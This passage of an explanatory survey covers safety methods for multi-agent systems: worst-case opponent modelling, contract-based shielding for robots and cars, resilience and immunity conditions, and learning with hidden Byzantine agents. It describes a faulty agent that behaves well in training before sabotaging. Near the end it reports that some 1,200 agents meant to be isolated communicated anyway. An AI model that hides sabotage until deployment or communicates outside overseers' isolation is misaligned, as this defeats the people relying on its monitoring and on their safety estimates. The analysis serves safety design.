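*Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proposes maximising the agent's worst-case payoff over every opponent model that is consistent with the records. Suppose a designer has 200 daylight recordings of a driver at the junction, and the driver yielded every time. A simple model might predict that the driver also yields at night. The conservative approach allows for any behaviour at night, so the car crosses in daylight and waits at night.

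Their algorithm, Constrained Self-Play, trains the agent against an opponent that tries to beat it but must match the recorded behaviour wherever there is data. This resembles the data-biased responses used in poker, which also leave the opponent free where data is missing. Wu and colleagues prove that if the algorithm converges, the agent's policy is close to the best available under this worst-case standard. Neural networks don't always converge in practice, so the proof may not apply to them. In experiments, the method did better than less cautious ones in a maze, a predator–prey game, simulated robot contests and a football game.

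*Safe Adaptation in Multiagent Competition* (Shen and How, 2022) studies an agent that adapts to an opponent while playing against it. To avoid the kind of overfitting seen in poker, the paper regularises the opponent model so that it does not fit recent evidence too narrowly. In simulated contests between two robots, the agent adapted to its opponent and remained hard for other opponents to exploit. This result depends on how good the tested opponents were at finding weaknesses. The attacks on KataGo show how much a test can miss if nobody trains an opponent specifically to break the policy.

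The worst-case approach has a stronger theoretical basis, but its guarantee still depends on how the designer interprets the records. If the driver in the 200 recordings met only cars that waited, the recordings contain no evidence of how the driver treats a car that crosses. A designer who sorts them only by time of day would treat daylight as well covered and send the car across. To avoid this, the designer has to include the other car's behaviour in the description of each situation. The conservative agent would then keep waiting, because no recording shows a car crossing.

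## Contracts between agents and assumptions about groups

A designer who controls the software of several agents can decide in advance how they treat one another, instead of working it out from recordings. Engineers who verify software call this method assume-guarantee reasoning. Each agent has an obligation and may rely on the others to keep theirs. The list of obligations, one per agent, is a contract. A contract is still an assumption about the agents' policies, but the designer enforces it.

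A shield enforces the agent's obligation by blocking any action that would break it immediately or make breaking it unavoidable later. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, define a shield as a rule that lists one or more allowed actions in each state, so that an agent choosing only from the list stays safe. The agent's policy, which may be learned, can pick any action on the list. Computing the list requires a model of what could happen next, but not of how likely each outcome is. The shield can operate from the first training step, so the agent can avoid collisions even early in training.

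### A corridor with room for one

Suppose two robots have to cross a corridor in opposite directions, and the corridor has room for only one. At each step, each robot either stays or moves. Moving takes it into the corridor, out at the far end, or back in if it has already crossed. The robots choose at the same moment and cannot communicate. The only unsafe situation is when both robots are in the corridor.

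A shield that assumes nothing about the other robot has to keep its own robot out forever, because the other might enter at the same moment. Two such shields are perfectly safe, and nobody ever crosses. This contract gets the robots moving:

- the westbound robot stays out until the eastbound robot has come out at the far end;
- once the eastbound robot is across, it does not go back in.

The shields then allow the following actions:

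| Eastbound robot is | Westbound robot is | Eastbound may | Westbound may |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | waiting | stay or move | stay |
| inside | waiting | stay or move | stay |
| across | waiting | stay | stay or move |
| across | inside | stay | stay or move |
| across | across | stay | stay or move |

Whichever allowed actions the robots combine, the next situation is again a row of this table, and no row has both robots inside.

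*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a one-step version of this problem. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. Only the joint choice of 1 is unsafe, and the team gets the highest reward if the first agent picks 1 and the second picks 0. Shields that make no assumptions allow each agent to choose only 0. If a contract requires the second agent to always choose 0, the first may choose 1.

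A contract also rules out some safe behaviour. For example, the westbound robot has to wait even if it arrives an hour early. Adalat and colleagues therefore prepare a library of contracts, each proved safe beforehand, and a learning algorithm tries them and favours those that earn the team the most reward. The team changes contracts only between episodes, because if one robot were still following the old contract when the other had begun the new one, both might treat it as their turn.

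### Why circular reliance can be sound

In the corridor, each robot can keep its obligation without help. Now suppose the two robots carry a heavy tray, and each has to keep its own end level. If either end drops, the tray slides and the other robot cannot hold on, so each robot can keep its obligation only if the other does.

Such reasoning easily goes wrong. If each robot at the corridor follows the rule "stay out, provided the other stays out", both can enter at once without breaking the rule, because neither robot's condition was met. Two such rules therefore don't guarantee that either robot stays out.

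Adalat and colleagues avoid the problem by reasoning forward in time. They show that every obligation holds at the start, and that if all of them have held so far, no combination of allowed actions can break any of them at the next step. So no agent can be the first to break its obligation, which means none ever does. This argument works for the tray if both ends start level and both shields allow only holding on.

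An algorithm works out where this argument applies. Let X be the set of all situations, each of which records the state of the world and how every obligation stands. The algorithm starts with W<sub>0</sub> = X and repeatedly computes

$$W_{k+1}=\{x\in X:\ \text{no obligation is broken at }x,\ \text{and some } R_1\times\dots\times R_n \text{ leads only into } W_k\}.$$

Here R<sub>i</sub> is a list of at least one action for agent i. Because the agents choose separately, every combination of one action from each list must lead into W<sub>k</sub>, whatever the random outcome.

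Suppose a robot needs one step to brake. If the westbound robot is rolling towards the entrance while the eastbound one is halfway along the corridor, neither robot has broken an obligation yet. But the westbound robot will be inside after the next step whatever the shields allow, so the algorithm removes this situation on its second pass. Later passes remove any situation that unavoidably leads to one already removed. Since X is finite and the sets only shrink, they eventually stop changing. The remaining set is a fixed point, and from every situation in it the shields can keep the team inside it.

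Adalat and colleagues certify a contract if its obligations together imply the safety requirement for the whole team and the starting situation lies in the fixed point. Their theorem then guarantees safety on every possible run, with no failure probability δ, provided that every agent chooses an action from its list at every step. The model must also include everything that can actually happen, and each agent must be able to work out its own list from what it observes. In the corridor, the westbound robot must be able to tell that the eastbound one has come out.

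### Reliance in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues had earlier avoided circular dependencies by numbering the agents and letting each one rely only on the obligations of agents with lower numbers, so the first agent relies on no others.

Their main example is a line of ten cars. An uncontrolled car leads, and each of the nine agents behind it must keep the gap to the car in front above 0 and below 200 metres. No shield can guarantee this for a car with another behind it without an assumption, because the car cannot stop the one behind from hitting it, and after a crash it stands still and can no longer control its gap. Brorholt and colleagues therefore number the cars from the back, and each car assumes that the one behind will not hit it. The shield of the car behind ensures this. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety divides responsibility between following cars similarly.

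The ordered method cannot certify the obligations in the tray example, because neither robot can go first. The designer also has to write the obligations by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art", whereas Adalat and colleagues search for them automatically. The ordered method is much faster, though, because each shield needs a model only of what its own agent observes, while the circular method builds a joint model that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

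### Tests of the two methods

Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars, two of them agents, and stopped after 12 hours with less than 3 per cent complete. When they cut the maximum gap between cars from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and separate shields took 3 seconds. At the full 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents could use copies of it.

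Brorholt and colleagues observed no safety violations when they evaluated the shielded cars. For comparison, they trained unshielded agents with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent learning algorithm, and gave them a penalty of 1,600 for every step in an unsafe state. These agents became safer with training but still violated the limits in a significant share of runs. The cars were meant to minimize the total of the gaps, which was 16,854 for the best MAPPO policy and 26,435 for the shielded cars. The MAPPO policy reached the lower total by driving very close to the car in front, at the risk of a crash.

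The other test was a simulated chemical plant with ten production units, each of which draws material from other units or buys it from outside. No unit may overflow, and the two that supply consumers may not run empty. The shields took less than a second to compute. This time the shielded agents also had the lowest cost, 172 compared with 291 for MAPPO.

Adalat and colleagues tested their method on six cooperative tasks with smaller teams:

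| Task | Learning agents | What must never happen | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of cars | 2 | a gap leaves its safe range | 12,001 | 22 |
| Routing on a grid | 2 | an agent's reserved route is blocked | 4,097 | 81 |
| Trains on a single track | 2 | deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
| Collecting food | 2 | a failed attempt to lift food | 4,097 | 390 |
| Doors and pressure plates | 3 | the runner loses its way back | 2 | 1 |
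| Warehouse | 2 | an empty robot stays in the way of a delivery | 1,369 | 16 |

In the grid, door and warehouse tasks, no set of ordinary separate shields can meet the requirement. In the door task, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a runner goes through to a goal. The runner must always have an open route back until it reaches the goal. A shield that accounts for the holders possibly walking off has to keep the runner out of the doorways, so the runner cannot cross. The certified contract requires the holders to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal.

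Where ordinary shields were available, contracts raised the team's reward close to that of a shielded team under central control. These comparisons measure reward, while the evidence for safety comes from the theorem. Each result comes from only three training runs. No task had more than three learning agents, so it is unclear how well the search for contracts would work with a team of nine.

### When one agent breaks its obligation

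Neither paper reports a test in which an agent breaks an obligation that others rely on, but the proofs show that shields built without assumptions about other agents would be unaffected. If the westbound robot's software fails, an eastbound robot with such a shield is still safe because it never enters the corridor.

With ordered contracts, an agent's failure can affect only its own guarantees and those of agents later in the order. Suppose the fifth car from the back loses its shield. Cars 1 to 4 keep their guarantees, because the proof for them uses only their own shields. Car 5 loses its guarantee, and so do cars 6 to 9, whose proofs rely on car 5 directly or through the cars between. In the chemical plant, a unit that runs dry can cause the units it supplies to run dry too, but those units can still avoid overflowing because each controls its own inlets. No other agent relies on the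 last one in the order, so the least reliable agent should go last if the designer can choose.

With circular contracts, a single forbidden action voids the theorem for the whole team, including the members that kept their obligations. Something may still survive in a particular task, but the designer has to trace it case by case. In the corridor:

- **The westbound robot has no shield.** It can enter while the eastbound robot is inside, and the eastbound robot's shield cannot prevent the collision.
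- **The eastbound robot has no shield.** Nothing can go wrong before it has crossed, because until then its shield blocks nothing. Afterwards it can go back in and meet the westbound robot.

Each robot is therefore at risk only while it is in the corridor. If it sees the other robot break the contract before entering, it can stay out. The runner in the door task is worse off, because a holder that steps off its plate can trap it on the wrong side of the door.

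A designer who can estimate how often each agent fails can also limit the estimated chance that the contract as a whole is broken. If five agents each have a 1 per cent chance of breaking their obligation during a mission, the chance that at least one does is at most 5 per cent, whether or not the failures are independent.

### Limits on the number of faulty agents

A designer can assume that at most a certain number of agents will misbehave, instead of requiring every agent to behave. According to Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern, in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2011), work on fault tolerance in computing traditionally divides the parts of a system into "good guys" and "bad guys" and guarantees that the system meets its goals as long as fewer than, say, a third or a half of the parts are bad. Game theory instead treats all players as pursuing their own interests.

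In an earlier paper with the same main title, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006), brought the two approaches together. They defined separate conditions for players who deviate to gain something and players who deviate for any reason at all. Let s be the policies that everyone has agreed to follow and U<sub>i</sub> player i's expected payoff. In the formal version given in *Gamu Blue* (2024), the conditions are:

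- **k-resilience:** if any group C of at most k players switches to other policies s′<sub>C</sub>, no member gains. That is, U<sub>i</sub>(s′<sub>C</sub>, s<sub>−C</sub>) ≤ U<sub>i</sub>(s) for every i in C.
- **t-immunity:** if any group T of at most t players switches to other policies s′<sub>T</sub>, nobody outside the group loses. That is, U<sub>i</sub>(s′<sub>T</sub>, s<sub>−T</sub>) ≥ U<sub>i</sub>(s) for every i outside T.

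A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient, but it may not be resilient to deviations by larger groups. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gives a game in which each player picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. In every other case, nobody gets anything. When all players pick 0, no player gains by switching alone, but any two gain by switching together.

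Resilience doesn't imply immunity. In another of Halpern's examples, n agents sit at a bargaining table. If all of them stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No group of any size gains by leaving, so the agreement to stay is k-resilient for every k. But it is not even 1-immune, because a single departure leaves everyone who stays with 0. If there are 100 agents and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaving by accident, any one agent can expect the other 99 all to stay only 37 per cent of the time. Staying then earns 0.74 on average, so a sensible agent would leave and take 1.

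Immunity is a demanding condition because t-immunity allows no harm from up to t deviators, though it gives no guarantee when there are more. The bound that Zhu, Jiang and Kong derived for deviating team members instead allows harm to grow with the number of deviators.

A policy combination that is both k-resilient and t-immune is (k, t)-robust. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) adds that a group of k must not be able to make all its members better off even with the help of the t faulty players. This matters if, for instance, a bidder can't gain by cheating alone but can profit when a broken server leaks the other bids. The paper also argues that limiting k is often reasonable because large coalitions are hard to coordinate. This argument is weaker for software agents that can exchange messages quickly and easily.

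Robust combinations other than ordinary Nash equilibria are not guaranteed to exist. They are easier to find if the players have a mediator, a trusted party that collects private information and tells each player what to do. According to Halpern's summary, players can always replace the mediator by talking among themselves if n > 3k + 3t, so allowing for one selfish deviator (k = 1) and one faulty player (t = 1) takes at least seven players. With cryptography and a trusted system of public keys, n > k + t is enough for an approximate version, which reduces the minimum to three players. Whether a limit on faulty players is useful therefore depends on the size of the group and the tools its members have.

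### Learning with a hidden faulty group

Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including appearing to work normally while doing damage. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team in which some agents are Byzantine and a central learner does not know which. In each step, the learner plans an action for every agent. The Byzantine agents see the whole plan and may replace their own actions. The learner then observes the reward and the next state, but not the actions the agents took.

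Sun and Wang evaluate a policy π by W(π), the lowest expected return that the faulty group could force on it. The highest W(π) of any policy, v*, is the team's security value against that particular group. If the learner uses policy π<sub>k</sub> in episode k, its security regret after K episodes is the sum of v* − W(π<sub>k</sub>) over those episodes. This regret measures how vulnerable the learner's policies were, whether or not anyone attacked them.

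The learner cannot observe W(π<sub>k</sub>), because it sees only the attack that took place. If m<sub>k</sub> is the expected return under that attack, then

$$v^*-W(\pi_k)=\big(v^*-m_k\big)+\big(m_k-W(\pi_k)\big).$$

The first bracket is the shortfall in expected return, which the learner can reduce. The second is the response gap, the amount by which the actual attack fell short of the worst possible one. With D<sub>K</sub> for the total response gap, Sun and Wang prove that their algorithm's expected security regret is at most

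$$\tilde O\big(H^2S\sqrt{AK}\big)+\mathbb{E}[D_K],$$

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of joint actions, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. If the group always attacks as damagingly as it can, D<sub>K</sub> is zero and the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero.

If the group holds back, the average regret may never shrink, and no algorithm can prevent this. Suppose a team sends a robot through either the left or the right passage in each episode, and a second, faulty robot can block one of the passages but has not yet done so. The team's records are the same whichever passage that is, so the team cannot tell which one is safe. Every episode uses the passage that is vulnerable in one of the two cases. If a blocked trip counts as a loss of 1, the regrets in the two cases therefore add up to K over K episodes, and in at least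 one case the expected regret is K/2 or more. This makes a saboteur that behaves well during training harder to guard against than one that attacks from the start.

The bound also rests on some strong assumptions:

- The same agents are faulty in every episode, and the physical environment does not change.
- The states and rewards that the learner sees are true, so faulty agents can corrupt actions but not reports.
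- One central planner chooses the intended actions of the whole team.
- In each episode, the algorithm can call on an oracle that nearly solves a difficult optimisation problem. Sun and Wang do not show that any efficient method exists.

The theorem holds for a faulty group of any size, but the benchmark falls as the group grows. If every agent is faulty, the plan has no effect, and v* is the worst return the agents can produce.

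The constants are also large. With two agents, two actions each, ten states and ten steps per episode, the full formula takes about 84 billion episodes to fall below the trivial limit (the maximum possible return in every episode). The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, reaching nearly 10 million for ten agents with five actions each. The result shows what is possible in principle, but it is not yet a practical way to certify a team.

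### Why independence matters

Sun and Wang let the faulty agents coordinate fully, much as Powers and colleagues let outsiders do. Designers who set a limit such as t = 1 often start from an estimate of how often a single agent fails and make the more convenient assumption that failures are independent.

Suppose five agents check the same action, any one of them can stop it, and each misses a danger with probability 0.01. If their failures are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.01<sup>5</sup>, or one in ten billion. If the five are copies that fail on the same inputs, the probability is 0.01, which is the same as with one checker and 100 million times as high as with independent failures.

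The small figure can be badly wrong even if the agents are not exact copies. If only a tenth of each agent's failures come from a flaw that all five share, the probability that they all fail together is at least 0.001, ten million times the independent figure. Assuming a limit on the number of faulty agents also becomes less safe, though by a smaller factor. In a system that tolerates one faulty agent, the limit is exceeded about 0.1 per cent of the time if the five agents fail independently and 1 per cent of the time if they are copies.

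The designer has to ask whether safety requires every agent to work or only one of them, because shared failures can lower the risk when every agent is needed. Suppose a contract needs all five agents to keep their obligations, and each agent breaks its own with probability 0.01. The contract fails 4.9 per cent of the time if the agents fail independently, but only 1 per cent of the time if they all fail together.

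The designer cannot tell how the agents' failures are related from each agent's separate record, just as separate records could not reveal correlated types. The designer has to test the agents together on the same inputs. If 300 joint tests produce no joint failure, the designer can rule out a joint failure rate above 1 per cent with about 95 per cent confidence, but that limit is still 100 million times higher than one in ten billion.

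Independence also requires that agents not influence one another, so designers often try to isolate them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated. Any safety estimate that treated them as 1,200 separate cases would have relied on a false assumption. Isolation alone would not have made the agents independent, because copies of one model can make the same mistake without communicating.
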